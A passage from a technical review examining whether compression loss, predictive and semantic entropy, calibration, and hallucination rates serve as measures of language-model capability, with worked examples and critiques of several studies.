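The format of a test also matters. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects. The usual prompt includes the four options, but Huang and colleagues left them out and compared how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question. MMLU scores correlated with compression at −0.89 in this format, but only −0.66 in the usual one. With the options included, Yi-34B's score rose from 55% to 76%, while Falcon-7B's fell from 42% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that some developers had trained their models heavily on multiple-choice questions. Their suspicion is reasonable, but comparing four options is also a skill, and compression of web pages predicted it poorly.

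They also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. To check for leaked test material, they looked at the 20% of tokens in each problem to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are high, the model was probably trained on the problem. By this check, the Qwen models had probably been trained on practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, and perhaps on test problems from one of them. The Qwen models scored well above the fitted line. Qwen-7B and Yi-6B compressed mathematics papers equally well, at 0.483 bits per character, but Qwen-7B averaged 35% on the tests and Yi-6B 28%.

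Excluding the Qwen models was justified, but it strengthened the mathematics correlation from about −0.89 to −0.95. The DeepSeek code models also scored above the trend line for code. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had trained on tasks similar to those in the tests, but kept them in because they had no reliable way to check.

### Whether scale explains both

Larger models trained with more computing power tend to compress text better and score higher on tests. Bits per character might therefore be only an indirect measure of how much a developer spent. The appendix makes it possible to check this by comparing models of about the same size.

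| Benchmarks | Models with 6 to 7 billion parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 7 | −0.81 |
| Coding | 10 | −0.96 |
| Mathematics, without Qwen | 8 | −0.94 |
| All twelve | 7 | −0.94 |

Model size alone doesn't explain test scores. Llama 1 with 65 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion compressed mathematics papers almost equally well (0.441 and 0.443 bits per character), and both averaged 35% on the mathematics tests.

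These samples are very small, however. With seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval around −0.81 runs from about −0.97 to −0.15, and leaving out Mistral weakens the correlation to −0.67. The seven models also differ little in how well they compress web pages, which tends to weaken a correlation, as it did for Wissler's students at Columbia.

Training data can affect both compression and test scores, even among models of the same size. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this reduced bits per character on Python from 0.354 to 0.268 and raised the average coding score from 14% to 33%. The correlation fits both the view that the model learned to program by learning to predict programs and the sceptical view that practice with code improved prediction and programming separately.

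A more informative test would be to lower the loss in several different ways and check whether scores improve each time. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) comes close to this. It compares models of several sizes, trained with different methods of stretching limited data, and finds that they all fall on one curve relating loss on held-out text to test results. Earlier studies found that models with the same loss tend to perform equally well even if one is larger or has trained on more text. This suggests that, at least among models trained in similar ways, knowing a model's size and amount of training text adds little to a prediction of its scores once its loss is known.

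Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, also compared models of roughly similar size (7 to 12 billion parameters used per token). Their measure divides the bits a model saves per token by the logarithm of the computing it needs per token. Models that did well on this measure tended to do well on tests in the same language or field. But a model can save more bits per token when its tokenizer packs more text into each one, and the measure correlates above 0.98 with the amount of text per token, so it is weak evidence about prediction itself.

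### Tests on newer models

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with several newer, much stronger code models and found no clear correlation between compression and test scores.

Xuyang and colleagues suspected that the tests didn't compare models fairly. Base models often solve a problem but give the answer in a form that the marking software can't read, and some developers raise scores by mixing instructions and answers into the first stage of training. The researchers therefore gave every model a short extra round of training on 4,995 examples in the format of the tests, stopping once the software could extract code from about 99% of the model's outputs. On one benchmark, this reduced the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B, a small model, from 136 to one.

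They then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. Bits per character again correlated with performance, at −0.956, but this time with the logarithm of the score. In a relationship like this, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If one reduction raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next of the same size raises it to 45%.

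Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found a straight line because it covered only a short stretch of this curve. The earlier data don't support this well. Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B and Code Llama 34B are about equally spaced in bits per character on Python, at 0.393, 0.310 and 0.226, and their average coding scores were 8.5%, 29.6% and 46.5%. If the second step had multiplied the score as much as the first, Code Llama 34B would have scored over 100%. Their evidence for the logarithmic fit is also weaker than it looks. They report a typical error of 0.057 for that fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the first error is in logarithms of the score, so the two aren't comparable.

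The shape of the relationship between compression and test scores may depend on how hard the tests are. On an easy test, scores level off near 100% as models improve, and on a very hard one they stay near zero for a long time before rising. The fits were also clearly worse for single tasks than for averaged scores, especially for code repair. One benchmark covering many programming languages showed no clear relation, partly because some models wrote long stretches of meaningless text after their answers.

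*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports another correlation between compression and test scores, across 47 openly available models and six benchmarks. But it defines compression as how much information a model's internal representations discard, so the result doesn't confirm the link between bits per character and test scores.

### When a lower loss does not raise scores

Developers would like to use the loss of small models to predict how well a large one will do on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

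Changing the text used to measure loss could also change which training data looked better. The models had trained on different collections of text, including C4, which consists of web pages, and RedPajama, a broader mix. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. RedPajama contains more code, which probably lowered its models' loss on code without helping them much in conversation.

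These failures don't contradict the strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found in 2024, because they used well-trained models and mostly averaged their scores, while Lourie and colleagues looked at one task at a time. Huang and colleagues also warned that their result might not hold for models too weak to do the tasks at all. Even for a single task, the result can depend on how the experiment is set up. Scores on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices.

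Researchers now often avoid single-task accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) confirms that it varies a lot during training and that averages over several tasks are steadier. They may also measure how many bits a model needs to encode the correct answer, which can show progress before the model gets anything right. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.1, it saves 6.6 bits, but it will still usually answer wrongly if another answer has a probability of 0.5. Measuring bits makes results easier to predict partly because it replaces the test score with another loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses this measure for its hardest tests, so part of its single curve relates one loss to another.

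Training choices can also weaken the link between loss and later performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on reasoning tasks after further training, but in some groups of models, those with lower loss did worse. The setting that gave the lowest loss did not always produce the best finished model. The link was weaker still in models that read chemical formulas. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) finds that loss kept falling as models and datasets grew, but performance on chemistry tasks improved only in some cases.

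A low average loss can also hide a decisive mistake, like the wrong drug in a long medical answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for copying strings of 0s and 1s. If a common type of language model can confidently copy some string however long it gets, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost no loss per digit. For example, if a model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a one and gives that final one a probability of 0.001, the mistake adds only about 0.01 bits per digit to the average loss.

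Even on yes-or-no questions, the more accurate model can have the higher loss. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has an average loss of 1.00 bits per question, while one that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has an average loss of 0.72 bits. Veličković and colleagues found that choosing models by perplexity failed mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

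All these comparisons use text that the models did not train on. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) supports this choice by arguing that pushing a model's loss on its training data below the entropy of that data must worsen its predictions on other text from the same source. If the training and held-out texts each have an entropy of 2 bits per token, the proof treats 4 as the lowest possible sum of the two losses. A model with a loss of 1.5 on the training text must then have a loss of at least 2.5 on the held-out text.

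The proof has a gap because a large enough model could store the training text word for word and still use the best possible probabilities for everything else, which would bring the sum below 4. The limit holds only if the size of the model counts towards the total, as it does in the Hutter Prize. The practical advice may still be good. Badger and Neligeorge trained a model with about 75 million parameters for many passes over only 50 million tokens, conditions in which models usually memorise. Training it to match the estimated entropy of each token, and not to go lower, gave a lower and more stable loss on held-out text. They use "generalization" to mean this loss, and did not show that the method improves test scores.

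### Measuring whole systems in bits

Many AI systems now combine a model with search engines, programming tools and software that checks the results. The model's loss doesn't measure what these tools contribute. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose measuring the whole system by how many bits of help it needs to produce an acceptable result.

If exactly one text is acceptable, they use arithmetic coding. If many results would do, such as any protein sequence with the required properties, they use a cheaper method. A language model's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so running the system again with the same seed gives the same output. The encoder tries up to N seeds until the system produces something acceptable, then sends the number of the seed. If none works, it falls back on arithmetic coding. The length of the code is

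1 + log₂ N bits (rounded up) if a seed works, or 1 + the arithmetic code if none does

With 1,024 seeds, a success takes 11 bits, 10 to identify the seed and one to tell the decoder which method to use. If spelling out a particular protein would take 200 bits, the system saves 189.

The value of a component is then the average number of bits it saves. If adding a search tool shortens the average code from 60 bits to 45, the tool is worth 15 bits. This measure can reveal progress on tasks that two systems both fail almost every time. But a component's value depends on what the system already has. If a search tool and a database supply the same fact, whichever one the researchers add first accounts for the bits saved.

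Qin and Zhang tried the method on reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering with retrieved documents, and compression of stories by their meaning. Adding components shortened the codes in all five settings. They describe these small experiments as exploratory and did not set out to rank real systems.

The method has some odd features as a measure of intelligence. The encoder has access to the target and can search for a good seed in advance, so a short code shows that the system can produce a good answer with the right hint, but not that it would find one alone. With 1,024 seeds, a system that succeeds on every attempt needs the same 11 bits as one that succeeds once in 500, provided the encoder finds a working seed for each. Shared tools also add nothing to the code length, so a system with a database of all the answers could have a very short code. Counting program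 size, as the Hutter Prize does, wouldn't easily solve this, because nobody could sensibly count the size of the internet against a system with a search engine.

### What compression can say about today's leading models

Most people use post-trained models, which Huang and colleagues excluded because those models no longer predict arbitrary text. Yuan and colleagues measured how much post-training worsens models' compression of ordinary text, and found the largest losses in the newest models, which go through more elaborate training. Post-training lowered the score of Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters, from 0.176 to 0.160 on their measure. A post-trained model can compress text worse than its own base model and still be more useful, so its bits per character don't belong on the 2024 line.

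A base model's loss may still help predict how good the finished model will be. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, where the researchers could control all the training data. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss on human games predicted the final puzzle scores well. In a similar experiment with a language model trained on mathematics, versions with more initial training also improved faster and reached higher scores. These are small models in narrow fields, so this may not hold for a general-purpose model.

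*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) supports the idea with larger experiments on three families of language models. Developers often train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Loss on new worked solutions after this first stage was a better guide than test scores to which version would be best after reinforcement learning. Whether the model could solve a problem at least once in a large number of attempts was also a better guide than test scores.

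Reinforcement learning strengthens successful answers, so the base model must already produce some. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research on "coverage", the probability that a base model gives to good answers. The research found that coverage matters for later training in ways that loss alone does not capture. Two models could have the same loss on ordinary text even though only one of them ever solves a hard problem, say once in 100 attempts, and so gives reinforcement learning a success to strengthen.

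A developer can measure all of this during training, and has good reason to treat a lower loss on relevant new text as a sign that average scores in that area will rise. Outsiders can rarely measure loss themselves, because the calculation requires the model's probability for every token in the text. Chat windows don't provide those probabilities, and many companies never release their base models. Yuan and colleagues could not properly measure even some downloadable models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because only the post-trained versions were public. For most leading models, the public therefore has test scores but no compression figure to compare them with.

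## Does a model's own uncertainty show how capable it is?

Unlike loss, predictive entropy can be calculated without checking a model's predictions against real text, so it would be a convenient measure of intelligence if it worked. Shim proposed a measure of this kind in July 2025 and revised it twice, most recently in February 2026. In Shim's view, intelligent behaviour lies between rigid repetition and randomness. A capable system should keep many possibilities open when it has little context, and settle on one once the context makes the answer clear.

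### From entropy to a cognitive profile

Shim runs a model on 1,000 overlapping passages from a book, all of the same length, and records the next-token distribution after each one. Three numbers summarise the results:

h = the average of the 1,000 entropies

H = the entropy of the average of the 1,000 distributions

u = h / H

Suppose a model reads two passages. It is certain that the next token is "tea" after one and "rain" after the other. Both entropies are zero, so h is zero. The average distribution gives each word 50%, so H is 1 bit and u is 0. If the model had instead given each word 50% after both passages, h and H would both be 1 bit and u would be 1. A low u therefore means that the model is nearly certain after each passage, but its predictions vary a lot between passages. The difference H − h is the information that the passage carries about which token the model will produce.

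The Entropy Decay Curve plots u for passages of 3, 9, 30, 90, 300 and 600 tokens. Shim calls this curve the model's cognitive profile, and reduces it to one number, the Information Gain Span (IGS):

IGS = u₃ × (1 − u₆₀₀)

The score is highest when a model is very uncertain after three tokens and very certain after 600.

The experiment covered the openings of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, *Ulysses* and an English translation of Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. It used Llama 3.3 (70.6 billion parameters) and two much smaller models, DeepSeek-R1 (8.19 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7.62 billion).

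| Model | Book | u after 3 tokens | u after 600 tokens | IGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | *Alice* | 0.8669 | 0.0150 | 0.8539 |
| Llama 3.3 | *Ulysses* | 0.8273 | 0.0265 | 0.8054 |
| Llama 3.3 | Kant | 0.8619 | 0.1946 | 0.6942 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Alice* | 0.5663 | 0.1688 | 0.4707 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Ulysses* | 0.5602 | 0.3806 | 0.3470 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kant | 0.5751 | 0.3541 | 0.3715 |
| Qwen 2.5 | *Alice* | 0.6164 | 0.0679 | 0.5745 |
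| Qwen 2.5 | *Ulysses* | 0.5902 | 0.3989 | 0.3548 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Kant | 0.6192 | 0.3906 | 0.3773 |

For Llama 3.3 on *Alice*, h after three tokens is 11.63 bits and H is 13.41, which gives a u of 0.8669. After 600 tokens, h is 0.116 and H is 7.735, so u is 0.0150. The score is 0.8669 × (1 − 0.0150), or 0.854. Shim interprets Llama's steep curve as a sign that the larger model uses context better.

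### Problems with the evidence

Shim did not compare the scores with any test of ability, or with the models' loss on the same books. Llama's u barely changed in a check on later parts of *Alice*, ranging from 0.865 to 0.870 after three tokens and from 0.015 to 0.017 after 600. The measurement is stable, at least within one book, but that doesn't show that it measures ability.

Three models are also too few to isolate the effect of size. The large model is a Llama and both small ones are Qwen models, so the gap between large and small could be due to size, design, training data or post-training.

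The two small models are close enough in size for a fairer comparison, and Qwen 2.5 scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on all three books. As a ranking of ability, this would be surprising, since DeepSeek-R1 is slightly larger, belongs to the newer Qwen3 line and had extra training in reasoning. The table shows that on *Ulysses* and Kant, Qwen 2.5 was less certain than DeepSeek-R1 after 600 tokens, and scored higher only because it was also less certain after three tokens.

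The highest score came from Llama 3.3 on *Alice*, which Shim suspects the model had memorised. Shim calls such a fall to almost zero uncertainty "entropy collapse" and suggests using it to detect test material that was in a model's training data. This is probably a better use for the curve than ranking models. But memorisation undermines the score, because a model that can recite a book scores higher than one that has to work out what comes next.

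*Ulysses* looks almost as suspicious, because Llama's entropy there fell to 0.22 bits per token. Shannon estimated that printed English carries at least 0.6 bits per character, which is over 2 bits for a typical four-character token, and Joyce is harder to predict than most writers. Kant's may be the only one of the three books that tested Llama's ability to predict unfamiliar text.

Llama's uncertainty after three tokens is also odd. Its entropy on *Alice* was 11.6 bits, equivalent to choosing at random among about 3,200 equally likely tokens, while the two small models had entropies of 5.5 and 6.3 bits. If all three models were well calibrated, their losses would equal their entropies, so Llama would be by far the worst predictor at this length, and IGS would give it a higher score for that. If they were not well calibrated, their entropies would be a poor guide to how well they predict.

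### A useless program with a perfect score

A program could give every token in its vocabulary the same probability when it has read only a few tokens. After a long passage, it could add up the ID numbers of the tokens it has read, use the total to pick a token from the vocabulary, and give that token a probability of 1.

After three tokens, every distribution is uniform, so h equals H and u is 1. After 600 tokens, the program always gives a single token a probability of 1, so h is zero. Different passages lead to different tokens, so H is above zero and u is 0. The program's IGS is therefore 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, the highest possible score. It scores higher than Llama 3.3 on every book, even though its choice of token has nothing to do with what the text says. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it would be right about once in 128,256 attempts, and its loss would be infinite because it gives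 the real next token a probability of zero whenever it is wrong.

A perfect predictor can also get the lowest score. If the text is a series of fair coin tosses, the best possible forecast is always 50–50, so u stays at 1 and IGS is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the text repeats the alphabet, a perfect predictor has no uncertainty left after three letters, so u₃ is 0 and the score is again 0.

Shim proves a result that connects u to the structure of a text. Suppose each token depends only on the m tokens before it, and H does not rise as the context grows. Then a perfect predictor's u reaches its lowest value once the context is m tokens long. But the proof assumes perfect prediction, which a measure of ability would need to test.

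The best defence of the score is that nobody trains models like the useless program. Training on real text tends to lower entropy and loss together. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), for example, finds that a model's next-token entropy fell consistently throughout its initial training. (As the title suggests, the paper links a similar decline in another kind of entropy, inside the model, to greater difficulty in learning new facts, so growing certainty isn't always an improvement.)

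There is little reason to use entropy as a substitute for loss here, even if the two are usually correlated. The real next token was in the book each time, so Shim could have calculated its surprisal from the same probabilities with almost no extra work.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A stronger idea is that a capable model should be confident on questions it gets right and unsure on those it gets wrong. Ordinary predictive entropy is a poor measure of this confidence because it also includes uncertainty about how to word the answer.

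Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with that problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their software asks a model the same question ten times and sorts the answers into groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. A second model usually makes that judgment. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest version of the formula, in which p is the share of answers in each group:

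semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Suppose eight of the ten answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon. The semantic entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. If all ten answers used different words and we counted each as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits. Calculating semantic entropy this way requires only the answers, so outsiders can use it on models whose developers don't publish their probabilities.

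Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. When they asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

They tested six models on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology and arithmetic, and compared several methods of identifying wrong answers. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1.

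| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model how likely its answer is to be true | 0.698 |
| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

A model's uncertainty contains useful information about its errors, especially after removing the part due to wording, as semantic entropy does. But semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model learned a common misconception in training, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, resulting in a semantic entropy of zero. The method can also raise a false alarm. One model, asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the software counted these as different answers.

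Semantic entropy is also better at comparing one model's answers with each other than at comparing models. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the study's models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The bigger models presumably knew more, but their semantic entropy was no better at detecting their mistakes. Asking the model whether its answer was true seemed to work better in larger models, so this kind of self-assessment may depend more on ability.

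Later papers propose improvements. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy fails in some situations because of the limits of entropy itself. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small changes to a model can greatly shift the probabilities of its answers, making any single entropy figure less reliable.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes how the model is trained rather than how its uncertainty is measured. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for correct answers. It earns another when a correct answer agrees with its other answers or a wrong answer disagrees with them. This should make agreement a better sign of correctness. So when a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the reason may be special training rather than greater ability.

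### Calibration in small and large models

If confidence were a sign of capability, more capable models should be better calibrated. The evidence for this is mixed and depends on the kind of model and the measure used.

To measure calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues asked a model each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its answers agree. The researchers tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, even though nobody had trained them for it. Post-trained models and base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not reliably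 well calibrated.

Their explanation is that a model can adjust its confidence during training only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. This is fairly easy for a one-word answer about a capital city, but much harder when the answer depends on a page of calculations the model hasn't done yet.

A small base model can therefore be well calibrated even though it knows far less than a large one. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) similarly found that the calibration scores of five models did not depend systematically on model size or subject difficulty, across three sets of questions ranging from common misconceptions to medical exams.

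A model's confidence can also refer either to one particular answer or to its success rate over many attempts at the same question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two, and calls the match between confidence and success rate capability calibration. If a model answers a question correctly in 7 of every 10 attempts, its ideal confidence by this standard is 70%, even when its latest answer is wrong. Capability calibration is closer to a measure of what the model can do, but it tests the accuracy of the estimate rather than the success rate itself, so a model that gave every question 0% confidence and failed them all would be perfectly calibrated.

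ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to state a probability along with each answer. They wrote 200 four-choice questions and kept them private. Some needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored the models with the Brier score:

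Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating a probability of 25% each time gives an average score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 82.7% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that it was not the best calibrated, but its score of 0.103 matched that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places.

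Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same company, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as evidence that scale improves calibration. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Someone who is right on 60% of the questions and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, worse than the random guesser. The larger models might have scored better only because they knew more answers. But a perfectly calibrated model can't have an expected score above 0.25, so the 0.367 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, is clear evidence of poor calibration.

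A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer made up for this lower accuracy by judging better which of their answers were likely to be right.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) uses expected calibration error, which separates calibration from accuracy more clearly. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of only 0.027, with average confidence and accuracy both at 83.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not nearly as well calibrated. The paper concludes that reliable confidence currently requires either a very capable model or training aimed at calibration. In its own experiment, such training did not make a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate, but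 it reduced the error only slightly, from 0.157 to 0.141, which is still far above the error for Opus 4.6.

These results don't support using calibration as a general measure of capability. Base models can be well calibrated at any size, and post-training can undo this, so a commercial model's calibration depends heavily on what its developer trained it to do.

### How often leading models guess

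Another way to test whether a model recognises its limits is to let it decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, consists of factual questions about law, health, software engineering and other fields. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

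The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October 2026, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 50%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

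A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong, since a model that knows most of the answers has few questions left to guess on. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. Combining these figures gives the approximate results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
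|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 38 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable gives far more correct answers and about eleven times as many wrong ones.

Among these models, guessing less is not associated with greater ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its 59% guessing rate, came second in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, and only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the factual questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon guessed least but scored nine points below Gemini 4 Carbon on the index.

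A developer can also change how often a model guesses without changing what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, though the model had the highest accuracy at the time. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But Artificial Analysis found almost the same accuracy for the two models, at 56% and 55%.

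### Whether knowing one's limits is part of intelligence

Artificial Analysis treats performance on the factual test as part of intelligence. The test is one of nine in its Intelligence Index, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". When Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis attributed Gemini's gains partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

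There is a good argument for counting a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty as part of its capability. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. It scores 60 − 40 = 20. A model with the same knowledge that could identify its 40 mistakes in advance would decline those questions, for zero points each, and score 60. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the reward an agent can earn, so on their view the second model would be more intelligent in any environment where mistakes reduce reward.

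The argument against is that a program with no intelligence could get a perfect hallucination rate of 0% by replying "I don't know" to every question. The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro also looks more like a change in behavior than in ability, because the newer model had no more knowledge than the old one.

Both arguments can be right, because the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one is different from the willingness to answer when unsure. It is reasonable to count that ability as part of intelligence, but the willingness to guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A student taking an exam with no such penalty should fill in every blank, even if the student knows exactly which answers are guesses.

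The hallucination rate doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is poor at recognising when it doesn't know something or whether its training rewarded it for answering anyway. Some of its errors may also be false beliefs it has no reason to doubt, rather than guesses. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by requiring the model to answer every question and state its confidence. If its wrong answers came with much lower confidence than its right ones, the model could already tell when it was guessing, and its developer could lower the rate just by having it decline whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

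## What happens to performance when a model's entropy is deliberately changed?

Comparing existing models can show that certainty and ability are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Training might lower a model's entropy and raise its test scores without either change affecting the other, just as getting older increases both a child's shoe size and reading ability. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing a model's entropy and measuring its scores again.

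Even deliberately changing a model's entropy doesn't fully isolate its effect on performance. The usual way to change entropy is to train the model further, which can also change the length and layout of its answers and the methods it uses. Any of these changes could cause a gain in performance that seems to come from the change in entropy.

### Learning from answers that software can check

Most of the experiments use or adapt reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is post-training on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the software gives a reward of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each answer by its advantage:

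advantage = (reward − average reward for that problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

In this field, a system's policy is its way of choosing actions, and each token a language model writes counts as an action. Policy entropy is predictive entropy averaged over the answers the model generates itself. It usually falls during this kind of training, often almost to zero. Researchers call this fall entropy collapse, a phrase Shim also uses for near-certainty on memorised books.

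### A law relating entropy to test scores

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in this way. Most of the change came early. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the rise in test scores. The scores followed a simple curve:

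R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the test score, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. The formula uses natural logarithms. With H in bits, exp(H) becomes 2^H, which is a number of equally likely options, as in perplexity. Under the law, a model's score falls linearly as this number rises.

Suppose a is 20 percentage points and b is 80.

| Policy entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of options | Score |
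|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 51.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 58.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 60% |

Entropy can't fall below zero, so this model couldn't score above b − a, or 60%, however long it trained. Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training and used it to predict the final scores of the Qwen2.5 models, with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

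However, the law describes training runs in which nobody interfered with the entropy. Entropy fell and scores rose throughout those runs, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues don't present the law as universal, and they note that researchers using other models or training data have seen different entropy patterns.

### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also worked out what drives the fall. For one type of training algorithm, the change in entropy after a small update is approximately

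change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log probability of an action, advantage of that action)

Here η is the size of the update. When more probable actions tend to have higher advantages, the covariance (Cov) is positive and entropy falls.

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, so its entropy is 0.72 bits. If the common answer is right and training raises its probability to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the rare answer is right and training raises its probability to 30%, the entropy rises to 0.88 bits. Base models tend to be more confident when they are right, so entropy falls more often than it rises. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive during training and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones.

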